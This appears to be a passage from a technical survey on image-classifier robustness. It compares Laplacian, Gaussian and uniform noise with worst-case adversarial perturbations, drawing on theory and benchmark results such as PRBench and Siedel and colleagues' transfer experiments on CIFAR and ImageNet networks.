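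The theorem allows ζ to lie anywhere between its two bounds, so it doesn't determine whether Laplacian or Gaussian noise is slightly harder at equal standard deviation. It is also looser for L1 noise when errors are rare. For p above 1, Franceschi and colleagues prove a second lower bound, which shrinks only as 1/√ln(1/ε). At p = 1 this second bound is zero, so only the first, which shrinks as √ε, is useful. At an error rate of one in a million, √ε is 0.001, while 1/√ln(1/ε) is still about 0.27. The heavy tails of Laplacian noise also have the most effect when errors are rare.

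### Random noise against the worst case, norm by norm

The weights no longer cancel when one compares noise with a worst-case attack in the same norm. Franceschi and colleagues show that, for weights pointing in a random direction, the factor d^(1/p)‖w‖ₚ′/‖w‖₂ approaches a function of d that depends on the norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, this function is √d ≈ 55 in L2, √(2d ln d) ≈ 222 in L1, and about 44 in L-infinity. The L1 factor converges slowly, and its typical value at this dimension is nearer 205.

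The following figures include the constant ζ for ε = 1.5% and assume random weights and an L2 distance of 0.1. That distance is realistic for CIFAR-10. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that fooled an ordinarily trained network, and the network's accuracy fell from 95% to 51% at a perturbation length of 0.1.

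| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Noise radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 100 | 67 |
| L2 | 0.1 | 2.55 | 26 |
| L-infinity | 0.0023 | 0.080 | 35 |

The L1 ratio is the largest because an L1 attacker puts the budget on the few values with the largest weights, while random L1 noise spreads the same budget over all 3,072 values and changes half of them in the wrong direction. The attacker has to change at least two values here, since no value can change by more than 1.

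The L1 ratio also depends heavily on the classifier. It is only 18 if all 3,072 weights are equal in size, but about 880 if only one weight is non-zero. The L2 ratio under Gaussian noise is 26 for any linear classifier. One can therefore calculate the worst-case L2 distance from a Gaussian noise radius, as Ford and colleagues did. Calculating a worst-case L1 distance from a Laplacian noise radius also requires knowing how concentrated the weights are. A good score under Laplacian noise is thus even weaker evidence about L1 attacks than a good score under Gaussian noise is about L2 attacks.

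### Between random and worst-case

The √d gap in L2 was already known. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) treats it as one end of a range by looking for the smallest label-changing perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. With m = 1 the direction is random, and with m = d the search is an ordinary worst-case attack. For a linear classifier, the smallest such perturbation is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary.

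Because of the square root, a little freedom helps the attacker a lot. If the attacker controls a random 1% of the dimensions, the necessary perturbation is only 10 times the minimum. For an ImageNet photograph, with about 150,000 input values, a fully random one would have to be about 400 times the minimum. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.)

Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four trained networks, with 1,000 images each. They divided the measured length by the predicted one, so a perfect prediction gives 1. When the subspace had a hundredth of the input space's dimensions, the average was 1.05 for a small network on handwritten digits, 1.10 for a similar one on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for both ImageNet networks, one of them VGG-19. Larger subspaces gave values closer to 1.

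In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues extended the test to other norms. They ran projected gradient descent inside random subspaces and found that its success depended on one quantity, the budget times (m/d)^(1/p′). The exponent is 1 for L-infinity attacks and ½ for L2 attacks. When they plotted success against this quantity, the curves for different subspaces nearly coincided, including those for a ResNet-50 tested on 10,000 ImageNet images. The same scaling follows from a linear model.

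L1 is again the exception, and Godfrey and colleagues analyse it separately. Its exponent would be 0, which would mean that the size of the subspace made no difference. A linear classifier with random weights shows roughly why. If an L1 attacker can change only a random tenth of the 3,072 values, the largest weight within reach is typically about 17% smaller than the largest overall, so the attacker loses little as long as one influential value remains.

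### The flat-boundary assumption

A neural network's boundary is curved, so these results need an assumption about how much it may bend. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. Their theorem for a fully random direction requires the ball's radius to be at least 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 0.1, the radius must be more than 1,500, while an all-black image and an all-white one are only 55 apart. Few networks are likely to meet this condition. However, it is sufficient but not necessary, and the measured lengths agree with the formula much better than the condition would suggest.

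Franceschi and colleagues use a more direct assumption, which they call the locally approximately flat model. It uses the plane tangent to the boundary at the boundary point nearest to the input, and two planes parallel to it, at (1 − γ) and (1 + γ) times its distance from the input. The boundary counts as locally approximately flat if, within a distance η of the input, every point on the input's side of the nearer parallel plane has the input's label and every point beyond the farther one has a different label. With γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat in that region. Under this assumption, the linear theorem still holds, with the bounds multiplied by 1 − γ and 1 + γ and the weights replaced by the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

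The boundary must stay between the two planes over a region as large as the noise. In the CIFAR-10 example, the noise vector is about 2.5 long and the boundary is 0.1 away, so the region must extend about 25 times that distance in every sideways direction. The proof still works if this holds only with high probability, which makes the assumption much easier to satisfy, because a direction in which the boundary bends strongly matters little if random noise rarely goes far along it.

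A rough calculation helps here. If κᵢ is the curvature of the boundary in direction i, and the noise has standard deviation s on each value, the boundary's average departure from the plane, at the places the noise reaches, is about

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i\kappa_i.$$

The decision boundary's bends towards the input and away from it cancel out. Their average effect depends only on the variance of the noise, so it is the same for Laplacian and Gaussian noise of equal standard deviation. A moderately curved boundary is therefore no reason to expect the two to give different scores.

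### The digit classifier and VGG-19

For the experiments, Franceschi and colleagues combined the theorem with the limit for random weights into one estimate of the noise radius:

$$\zeta_0\sqrt d\,\left(\frac{\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{2p-1}{2(p-1)}\big)}{\sqrt\pi}\right)^{1-\frac1p}\|r_p^*(x)\|_p.$$

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, and ζ₀ is a constant fitted to data. The estimate works only for p above 1, because the expression grows without limit as p approaches 1. L1 noise requires the bounds or the separate limit with ln d instead.

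The first test used a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 84% accuracy on the test set. For 1,000 test images and a range of values of p, the test measured the radius at which 1.5% of the noise draws changed the label. The distance to the boundary could be computed exactly because the classifier is linear. With ζ₀ at about 0.72, the estimate closely matched the measured radii for every p tested.

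The second test used VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, again with ε = 1.5%. It reused the constant from the digit classifier without refitting it, so the estimate was a real prediction. The estimate again came close to the measured radii, even though VGG-19 is far from linear and has almost 200 times as many inputs as the digit classifier. The distances to the boundary came from an approximate search, which can miss the nearest point.

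A single constant can't be exactly right for every norm, though. With random weights and normally distributed movement, ζ₀ should be about 0.65 in L2 and 1.13 in L-infinity. Trained weights aren't random, and the fitted value presumably accounts for some of the difference. These deviations are small compared with the overall trend, since the predicted radius falls by a factor of about 320 between L1 and L-infinity for a digit image and about 60,000 for an ImageNet one. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the change of units between norms, but they are too coarse to detect a difference of a few per cent between Laplacian and Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation.

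The proven lower bound also weakens as the number of classes grows. With L classes, it uses ζ₁(ε/(L − 1)) instead of the two-class constant ζ₁(ε), because noise might cross any of L − 1 boundaries. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this makes the bound about 32 times weaker, but in the experiments the two-class constant still gave a valid lower bound.

Franceschi and colleagues also used the estimate to predict how coarsely an image's brightness values can be rounded before VGG-19's label changes. Rounding errors behave roughly like uniform noise, the L-infinity case. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 images, and most kept their label with only eight brightness levels (3 bits). If those levels were evenly spaced, the rounding error would have a standard deviation of about 9 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

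### Noise on white pixels

The last experiment tested Gaussian noise that depends on the image, as some sensor noise does. Only pixels brighter than a threshold received noise, with a variance proportional to their brightness. Franceschi and colleagues gave every image the same total variance, so the noise was strong in images with few bright pixels and weak, but spread over almost every pixel, in mostly white images.

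For such noise, the √d in the L2 ratio becomes ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂, where Σ is the matrix of noise variances. If the weights are unrelated to brightness, this factor is still about √d, however few pixels carry the noise. At ε = 15%, the theory predicts that the ratio of noise radius to boundary distance is between ½√d and 2√d, or roughly 190 to 780 for VGG-19.

Most of the 30,000 ImageNet images roughly obeyed these limits, but VGG-19 tolerated more noise than the upper limit predicted on some images with a lot of white. Franceschi and colleagues suspect that the assumption of random weights fails for these images, because white pixels are often background and the direction of the boundary is probably not random with respect to the background. The formula supports this explanation. If a white background fills 80% of an image but accounts for only 15% of the squared weights, the predicted ratio is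 about 2.2√d, just over the limit.

Laplacian noise also concentrates its largest changes on a few pixels, but those pixels differ from draw to draw and don't depend on the image. The same mechanism therefore can't make a network more tolerant of it.

### How flat trained networks are

Direct measurements mostly support the flat model for random noise. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks and found it close to zero in the large majority of directions. The few strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image, and the networks were much more sensitive to noise within the 200 most curved shared directions than to noise outside them. Random noise had only 25% of its length in this subspace, compared with 60% or more for worst-case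 perturbations. The 25% is the share expected for any 200 of the 3,072 directions, and independent Laplacian noise would have about the same share.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 and a larger network. They argue that earlier papers used inconsistent curvature formulas without deriving them, which makes the older numbers less reliable. With their own formula, the decision boundary was again much flatter in random subspaces than in subspaces found by worst-case attacks. In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near an input image tended to curve away from it, which would make random noise slightly less harmful than it would be with a flat boundary.

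*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) concludes that the flat model of the decision boundary can't fully explain why a single perturbation can change the labels of so many images. These perturbations exploit directions in which the boundary curves near many images, and random noise mostly misses those directions.

In the experiments of Ford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear relation. Its boundaries were farther away than the relation predicted from its errors under Gaussian noise. This is surprising because Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which might suggest that adversarially trained networks would follow the relation best.

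The number of nearby classes may explain this. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training usually increases the variety of wrong classes close to an image. If nine flat boundaries lay at the same distance in perpendicular directions, each causing a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the total error rate would be about 8.6%. The formula for a single boundary would give a distance of 0.14 instead of the true 0.23. Noise tests may therefore understate how much adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary, even if every boundary is flat.

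## Uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian noise in the PRBench comparison of defences

The experiments on the digit classifier and VGG-19 were too coarse to detect a difference of a few per cent between Laplacian and Gaussian noise, and they included no defended networks. In PRBench, a more direct test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*) trained the same networks in several ways and tested them under uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian noise at the same nominal radius γ.

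PRBench's main comparison uses five versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, three were trained with uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian noise respectively, and the fifth had adversarial training, with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each batch of images. The training radius was 8/255, or about 0.031. The models were tested at this radius, rounded to 0.03 in the results, and at three larger ones, the largest of which, 0.12, is nearly four times the training radius.

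For each test image, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noise samples and counted how often the network gave the right label. They then averaged over the images that the network got right without noise. The results, in per cent, are:

| Test noise | Training | γ = 0.03 | γ = 0.08 | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Ordinary | 97.6 | 76.2 | 61.7 | 47.1 |
| Uniform | Uniform noise | 99.1 | 90.9 | 82.3 | 70.5 |
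| Uniform | Gaussian noise | 99.4 | 96.2 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| Uniform | Laplacian noise | 99.5 | 96.3 | 92.0 | 84.4 |
| Uniform | Adversarial | 99.6 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| Gaussian | Ordinary | 96.2 | 61.9 | 44.2 | 30.6 |
| Gaussian | Uniform noise | 98.7 | 82.5 | 67.4 | 49.3 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian noise | 99.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Gaussian | Laplacian noise | 99.3 | 92.1 | 82.1 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian | Adversarial | 99.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
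| Laplacian | Ordinary | 96.0 | 61.0 | 43.2 | 29.8 |
| Laplacian | Uniform noise | 98.7 | 81.9 | 66.3 | 48.1 |
| Laplacian | Gaussian noise | 99.2 | 91.9 | 82.7 | 69.4 |
| Laplacian | Laplacian noise | 99.3 | 91.8 | 81.3 | 65.2 |
| Laplacian | Adversarial | 99.5 | 96.6 | 94.3 | 91.3 |

At each radius, the five networks rank in the same order under Gaussian noise as under Laplacian noise. Adversarial training comes first, uniform-noise training fourth and ordinary training last. Under both test noises, the networks trained on Gaussian and Laplacian noise swap second and third place as γ grows.

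Laplacian noise gives slightly lower scores throughout, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Each average covers roughly 9,500 images with 100 draws each, so the randomness of the draws causes an error of only about 0.05 points, and most of these gaps are real. Differences of a tenth of a point between two training methods mean less, because retraining either network from a new random start would probably change its score by more than that.

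Uniform noise is milder than Gaussian or Laplacian noise. At γ = 0.12, the undefended network keeps 47.1% of its correct labels under uniform noise and about 30% under each of the other two.

### What γ fixes

For uniform noise, γ is the largest change that any input value can receive, so the standard deviation is γ/√3, or about 0.577γ. For Gaussian and Laplacian noise, Zhang and colleagues say only that they constrained the perturbations to the radius. They don't explain how γ determines σ or b, or how they handled noise values that exceeded the radius.

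For all five networks, the score under Gaussian noise at γ = 0.08 is within a quarter of a point of the score under uniform noise at γ = 0.10. If standard deviation determines the damage, as it does for a linear classifier with many similar weights, one can estimate the standard deviations of the Gaussian and Laplacian noise from the uniform scores. Interpolating between the undefended network's uniform scores gives a standard deviation of about 0.719γ for the Gaussian noise at γ = 0.08 and 0.728γ for the Laplacian.

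One simple rule produces almost exactly these values. Suppose the program sets σ = γ or b = γ, then clamps every noise value to between −γ and γ. The expected squares are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(t^2,\gamma^2)\big]=0.516\,\gamma^2\ \text{(Gaussian)},\qquad 2\Big(1-\frac2e\Big)\gamma^2=0.528\,\gamma^2\ \text{(Laplacian)},$$

and the standard deviations are 0.718γ and 0.727γ.

Other obvious rules don't fit the scores. Without clamping, the standard deviations would be γ for Gaussian noise and 1.41γ for Laplacian noise, and the two would give very different scores. If the program redrew values outside the limit instead of clamping them, the standard deviations would be about 0.54γ and 0.50γ, and both noises would be milder than uniform noise. The program therefore probably clamps the noise at a scale of γ, but this is inferred from the scores, not documented.

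The same rule explains the small gap between Gaussian and Laplacian noise. The clamped Laplacian noise has a 1.2% larger standard deviation. Near γ = 0.10, the undefended network loses about 0.8 points for each 1% increase in the size of the noise, so the expected gap is about 0.94 points, compared with a measured gap of 0.96.

Clamping also gives Laplacian and Gaussian noise almost the same distribution. With a scale of γ, 37% of Laplacian values and 32% of Gaussian values exceed the limit and are set to exactly γ or −γ. The average absolute change is 0.632γ for Laplacian noise and 0.631γ for Gaussian noise. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, falls to about −1.4 for both, from 3 for Laplacian noise and 0 for Gaussian noise, so both have lighter tails than an ordinary Gaussian.

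If the inference is right, we can learn little from the close agreement between the two sets of scores about ordinary Laplacian noise, which includes rare changes far larger than PRBench allows. A tester who copied PRBench's scale but not its clamping would run a much harder test under the same name.

Other networks in PRBench also score about the same under uniform noise at 0.10 and Gaussian noise at 0.08. An undefended VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 scores 65.3% under uniform noise and 65.4% under Gaussian noise. The scores are 31.7% and 31.8% for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of the data with 100 classes, and 89.7% and 89.9% for a small version of ViT, a transformer-based image classifier.

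MNIST is an exception. Its radii run from 0.30 to 0.45, and at 0.45 an undefended four-layer network scores 83.5% under uniform noise, 92.5% under Gaussian noise and 92.0% under Laplacian noise. If the same rule applies, uniform noise should be the mildest of the three. Clipping doesn't explain the result, because on a black background it would still leave the uniform noise smaller than the others. The scales may follow a different rule at these radii, or this network may respond to more than the noise's standard deviation.

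The network trained on uniform noise does worse than those trained on Gaussian and Laplacian noise even when the test noise is uniform, which may also be due to the size of the noise. If the clamping rule applied in training too, the Gaussian training noise had a standard deviation 24% larger than the uniform training noise. Under uniform test noise, the uniform-trained network falls to 85.3% at a radius of about 0.093, whereas the Gaussian-trained network falls to that score at 0.12, a radius 29% larger. This advantage is about what one would expect from training on stronger noise of any shape.

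### Counting all the test images

The scores so far leave out images that a network misclassifies without noise. The five networks differ in clean accuracy, the share of test images they classify correctly without noise. Ordinary training reaches 94.85%, and the three kinds of noise training reach 93.3% to 94.2%. Adversarial training reaches only 83.83%, so its noise scores leave out about one image in six.

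Multiplying a score by clean accuracy gives the average share of all test images that are right both before and after noise, which is slightly below retained accuracy. Under Laplacian noise, the products in per cent are:

| Training | No noise | γ = 0.03 | γ = 0.08 | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 91.1 | 57.8 | 41.0 | 28.3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 92.9 | 77.1 | 62.4 | 45.3 |
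| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 92.6 | 85.8 | 77.2 | 64.8 |
| Laplacian noise | 93.6 | 92.9 | 85.9 | 76.1 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 83.4 | 81.0 | 79.1 | 76.5 |

Adversarial training now leads only at radii of 0.10 and above. At 0.03 it comes last, nearly eight points behind the undefended network, and at 0.08 it is still about five points behind training on Gaussian or Laplacian noise. Its accuracy starts low but falls by only seven points between no noise and the strongest noise, so it overtakes the others as the noise grows.

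Gaussian test noise ranks the defences in the same order as Laplacian noise at every radius. Under uniform noise, however, Gaussian-noise training stays ahead of adversarial training at all four radii, although its lead at 0.12 is only 79.6% to 79.5%. Two testers using the same radii could therefore recommend different defences for γ = 0.10 if one used uniform noise and the other Laplacian.

They would differ over noise strength. With the inferred standard deviations, adversarial training starts to outperform Gaussian-noise training at about 0.07, or about 18 grey levels out of 255, under all three noises. For applications with weaker noise, Gaussian-noise training is the better choice for this network. It is also faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the training data compared with 30 for adversarial training.

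The noise strength at which adversarial training overtakes Gaussian-noise training depends on the network. For the small ViT, which had been pre-trained on other data, Gaussian-noise training still leads under Laplacian noise at γ = 0.12. The network is right both before and after the noise on 81.9% of all images with Gaussian-noise training and 79.0% with adversarial training. Without a defence, the figure is 75.8% for this network and 28.3% for ResNet-18. The choice of architecture makes a much larger difference here than the choice between the two defences.

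### Which denominator to use

Zhang and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues to support leaving out misclassified images. Li and colleagues hold that a misclassified input should have a robustness of 0, but an image with a score of 0 still counts in the average, unlike one that is left out. Their rule gives the products in the second table, where adversarial training comes last at the smallest radius.

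The PRBench score measures how stable a network's correct answers are, which helps separate the effect of noise from ordinary mistakes. A score over all inputs is usually more useful for choosing a defence, because the score over correct answers alone leaves out the main drawback of adversarial training.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that adversarial training can be overly conservative and give up too much ordinary performance. It therefore proposes a training method between the average and the worst case. For each image, the method samples several perturbations and trains on the average loss among the worst of them, a quantity known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

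In PRBench, with 20 uniform draws per image, CVaR does worse than plain uniform-noise training on clean accuracy and on the average noise score at every radius. It also takes 61 seconds per pass instead of 3. The ResNet-18 results therefore support Robey and colleagues' complaint about adversarial training more than their proposed remedy.

Robey and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, which counts the images whose probability of keeping the right label under noise is at least 1 − ρ. Zhang and colleagues found that the accompanying code appeared to include images misclassified without noise, so they restricted the score to correctly classified images. With ρ = 0.01 and uniform noise at γ = 0.03, 89.8% of these images pass for the undefended network, 94.9% for uniform-noise training and 98.0% for adversarial training. As a share of all test images, the figures are 85.2%, 89.4% and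 82.2%, and adversarial training again drops from first to last.

A threshold of 1% is also hard to check with 100 draws. An image passes if at most one draw causes an error, so an image with a true error probability of 2% still passes about 40% of the time. The average score over many images avoids this problem and is therefore better suited to detecting small differences between noises.

The denominator also affects generalization error, the difference between a network's scores on training images and on test images. For adversarial training at γ = 0.03, PRBench reports a generalization error of 11.4 points under uniform noise. But the test score is 99.63%, and no score can exceed 100%, so the gap could be at most 0.37 points. The reported gap must therefore use a different denominator, most likely all the images. It would then mostly reflect how much better the network classifies training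 images than test images, with or without noise.

The shape of the noise hardly affects these gaps either. For adversarial training they are 11.4, 11.24 and 11.21 points under uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian noise, and for Gaussian-noise training they are 5.69, 5.67 and 5.60. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the larger gap in adversarial training. Their upper bound for it contains a term that grows with γ and doesn't vanish as the training set grows. Their analysis of noise training lacks this term and relies on the smoothness of the loss rather than on a particular noise distribution. An upper bound can't prove that the actual gap is larger for adversarial training, but the measured gaps are consistent with that explanation.

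### The same defences under worst-case attack

Uniform-noise training keeps 99.1% of correct labels under uniform noise at γ = 0.03, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.0%. AutoAttack combines several worst-case attacks, some using the classifier's internal workings and others only querying its outputs. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences against worst-case attacks, uses AutoAttack as its standard test because it gave more reliable results than the attacks in the defences' original papers in almost every case.

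The adversarially trained network has an accuracy of 46.3% under AutoAttack. This figure counts all test images, unlike the noise scores, so the two aren't directly comparable. Among the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, about 55% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, while 99.6% of labels stay correct under uniform noise at γ = 0.03.

The linear model suggests why noise training helps so little against an attacker. In the CIFAR-10 example with random weights, the L-infinity distance to the boundary was about 0.0023, so a classifier would have to move its boundary more than 13 times as far away to withstand a budget of 8/255. Uniform-noise training achieves much less. The undefended ResNet-18 scores 76.2% under uniform noise at γ = 0.08, and the noise-trained one falls to that score at about γ = 0.11, a useful gain of 38% in the noise it can tolerate.

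CVaR training does better under 20 steps of PGD, with an accuracy of 33.5%, but its accuracy is 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack with a different objective. The training has probably made PGD's search less effective without moving the decision boundary far enough from the inputs. Testing with noise, or with only one worst-case attack, would not have revealed this.

### Whether noise robustness comes free

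Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also improves robustness to noise as a by-product, while training on noise does not make a classifier robust to worst-case attacks. They then propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at noise.

Zhang and colleagues base part of their case on a composite score of seven measures, including clean accuracy, noise robustness, worst-case robustness and training time. They rescale each measure to a common range and average them. The adversarial methods rank highest when all weights are equal, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the weights. Developers might give more weight to worst-case robustness for a safety-critical system and to clean accuracy for a consumer product. The two noise measures also leave out misclassified images, which favours methods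 with low clean accuracy.

Some adversarial methods lose less accuracy than others. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant called KL-PGD, which searches for the perturbations that most change the network's output probabilities, then trains on the correct labels. It reaches 87.6% accuracy without noise, almost four points above standard adversarial training, and has similar accuracy with noise. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.8%. AT-PR generates several worst-case perturbations per image and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of errors. It reaches 86.4% without noise and 44.0% under AutoAttack, but takes 160 seconds per pass.

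These variants make the hypothesis more plausible, but noise robustness still has a drawback if it comes with a loss of seven or eight points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues present the hypothesis only as an observation under their current test settings and invite others to confirm or refute it. They don't consider methods aimed at noise obsolete, and they acknowledge that noise-based training has higher clean accuracy and smaller generalization gaps.

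Zhang and colleagues' own results include a counterexample on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Under Laplacian noise at γ = 0.12, a ResNet-18 trained with Gaussian noise keeps 96.2% of its correct labels, compared with 95.4% for adversarial training, even though counting only correctly classified images favours adversarial training. Over all test images, the gap widens to 92.5% against 86.1%. Their public leaderboard lists clean accuracy and results for each of the three noises separately, so readers can repeat this calculation for other networks and datasets.

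## Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

If the size of the noise matters much more than its shape, a network trained on Laplacian noise should handle Gaussian noise about as well, and the reverse. PRBench's noise-trained networks did so, but PRBench probably clamped its noise, which would have made the two kinds nearly identical. Siedel and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer between random noises. They trained three convolutional networks (a WideResNet, a DenseNet and a ResNeXt) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and tested them on noise from nine norms at ten strengths each.

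### The nine noises

The nine values of p are 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 200 and infinity. Below p = 1 the formula no longer gives a true norm, but it still measures size. For L0, the budget is the share of input values that the program sets to 0 or 1 at random, which is salt-and-pepper noise applied to individual colour values. For L-infinity, the program adds a uniform random number between −ε and ε to every value.

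For the other seven, it draws uniformly from the Lp ball of radius ε by rescaling independent random numbers. The L1 and L2 tests are therefore practically Laplacian and Gaussian noise at a fixed norm, as in the experiments of Franceschi and colleagues.

Siedel and colleagues chose the strengths by hand so that each norm would harm an ordinary network about equally. On CIFAR images, the L1 budgets run from 12.5 to 200 and the L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5. Dividing the L1 budgets by the conversion factor of 39 gives L2 norms from 0.32 to 5.1, so the strongest Laplacian and Gaussian noises differ by only 2%. Matching the harm by trial gave almost the same scale as matching the standard deviation.

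### What carried over

The main score, the average noise error, is the mean error rate over all 90 combinations of norm and strength. A second score is the mean error rate over 15 corruptions other than pixel noise, such as blur, weather and compression, at five severities. The table gives both scores as percentages for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. The typical change is the root mean square change per input value, calculated from the sampling method.

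| Training noise | Budget | Typical change | Error on clean images | Average noise error | Error on other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.2 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| L0 | 0.01 | at least 0.050 | 24.1 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| L0.5 | 150,000 | 0.044 | 26.4 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| L1 | 50 | 0.023 | 25.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| L1 | 100 | 0.046 | 29.1 | 34.1 | 46.3 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.018 | 24.8 | 44.1 | 45.7 |
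| L2 | 2.5 | 0.045 | 29.0 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| L-infinity | 0.04 | 0.023 | 28.9 | 37.4 | 47.0 |
| L0, L2 and L-infinity mixed | ten each | – | 26.0 | 28.4 | 41.8 |

Training on the stronger L1 or L2 noise cuts the average noise error by about 19 points, and the two results are one point apart. At the weaker setting, the L1 network's error is 2.2 points lower, but its training noise was also 28% larger. Interpolating between the two L2 results suggests that an L2 network trained at that larger size would have an error of about 41.7%, practically the same as the L1 network's. At the stronger setting, the difference in size explains only about 0.2 points of the one-point gap. The rest could come from the shape of the noise or from random variation between training runs. Siedel and colleagues recommend repeated runs in future work for this reason.

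Averaged over all networks and datasets, robustness carried over between all norms except L0. Noise with a low p was better for training. Networks trained on L0.5 or L1 noise even did better against L-infinity noise than networks trained on it. Some of this advantage may come from strength, since the L1 training noise on CIFAR was 9% to 46% larger than the L50 noise. But strength can't explain the L0.5 result in the table. The L0.5 network's training noise was nearly the same size as the stronger L2 network's, yet its noise error is slightly lower and its clean error is 2.6 points lower. L0.5 noise has very heavy tails, so the median size of its changes is about a quarter of the standard deviation, compared with two thirds for Gaussian noise, and most of the image stays nearly intact. Laplacian noise lies between the two in shape but shows no such reduction in clean error.

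The L-infinity row is odd because uniform noise between −0.04 and 0.04 has the same standard deviation as Laplacian noise with an L1 budget of 50, yet training on the uniform noise reduced the noise error by 4.5 points more and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.2 points more. Stronger noise would have both effects, so the program may have added more noise than the description implies, for instance by moving every value up or down by the full 0.04.

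### Why salt-and-pepper noise is different

Networks trained on L0 noise became very robust to it, but they were less robust to every other kind of noise than networks trained on the other noises. Training on the other noises didn't protect well against L0 noise. Weak training noise doesn't explain the L0-trained networks' lower robustness to other kinds, because at a budget of 0.01 the typical change is at least 0.05, more than in any other single-noise row of the table. The program concentrates that change on about 31 of the 3,072 values.

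The same gap appears with faint noise. Siedel and colleagues measured how much barely visible random changes raise the error relative to the error on clean images. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the rise was 12.4% without noise training, about 8% after L0 training and close to zero after training on any other norm. L0 training still helped somewhat against other noises. L0 tests make up only a ninth of the average noise error, so the error on them would have had to drop by 73 points to account for the whole eight-point fall in that average.

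Siedel and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the norm balls overlap. They drew 1,000 random points from an L2 ball of radius 4 and 1,000 from a ball of another norm, then counted how many points from each ball also lay in the other. For L1 and L2, one ball contains most of the other's points at nearly every radius. The exception is between L1 radii of about 157 and 177, where neither ball contains the other's typical points. For L-infinity, this gap runs from about 0.125 to 0.27, about a factor of two. For L0, it runs from about 0.02 to 1, because Gaussian noise changes every value and so lies outside any L0 ball that allows only some values to change.

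Containment is weak evidence that two noises are similar. A large L2 ball contains every point of a small one, yet noise drawn from the two balls differs greatly in strength, and points drawn from the large ball almost never fall in the small one. The width of the gap is more informative because it measures how much the shapes of two noises differ at equal strength.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, offer another way to look at it. They expand the training loss ℓ around the clean image x and average over the noise. For Gaussian noise this gives

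$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\delta)]\approx \ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

As with a curved boundary, only the variance of the noise matters here, so Laplacian noise of the same standard deviation has the same effect on training, to this order. Salt-and-pepper noise that replaces each value with probability q adds a term of a different kind:

$$q\sum_i\Big(\tfrac12-x_i\Big)\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}.$$

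It appears because the noise doesn't average to zero. The noise pulls black and white pixels towards grey, so training on it makes the network less sensitive to high contrast. The expansion holds only for small changes, and salt-and-pepper noise makes large ones, so the omitted terms may matter just as much. A simpler possible explanation is that a network can learn to ignore isolated extreme values and rely on their untouched neighbours, which helps little when every value is slightly wrong.

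Siedel and colleagues conclude from the overlap and the transfer results that testing on many different norms with p above 0 is largely redundant. Their mixtures support this, since a DenseNet trained on a mixture of all nine norms had a noise error of 29.7% and a clean error of 27.5%, both worse than with the mixture of three in the table. The conclusion also applies to their own average noise error, because eight of its nine parts measure nearly the same thing. It's less clear why training on a mixture beats training on a single noise by so much. The mixture adds L0 noise, but it also covers ten strengths per norm, including those used in the test, whereas each single-noise network trained at only one strength.

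### Corruptions other than pixel noise

Training on a single noise did little to reduce the error on blur, weather or compression. In the table, training on the stronger L1, L2 and L-infinity noises gave a slightly higher error on these corruptions than training without noise. On Tiny ImageNet, averaged over the three networks, the reported single noises raised this error by between 0.05 and 2.2 points, and the mixture of three reduced it by only 0.7 points. TrivialAugment is a method that applies random image edits during training. Adding the mixture to it cut the DenseNet's noise error on CIFAR-100 from 42.7% to 25.3% but raised the error on other corruptions from 33.3% to 37.4%.

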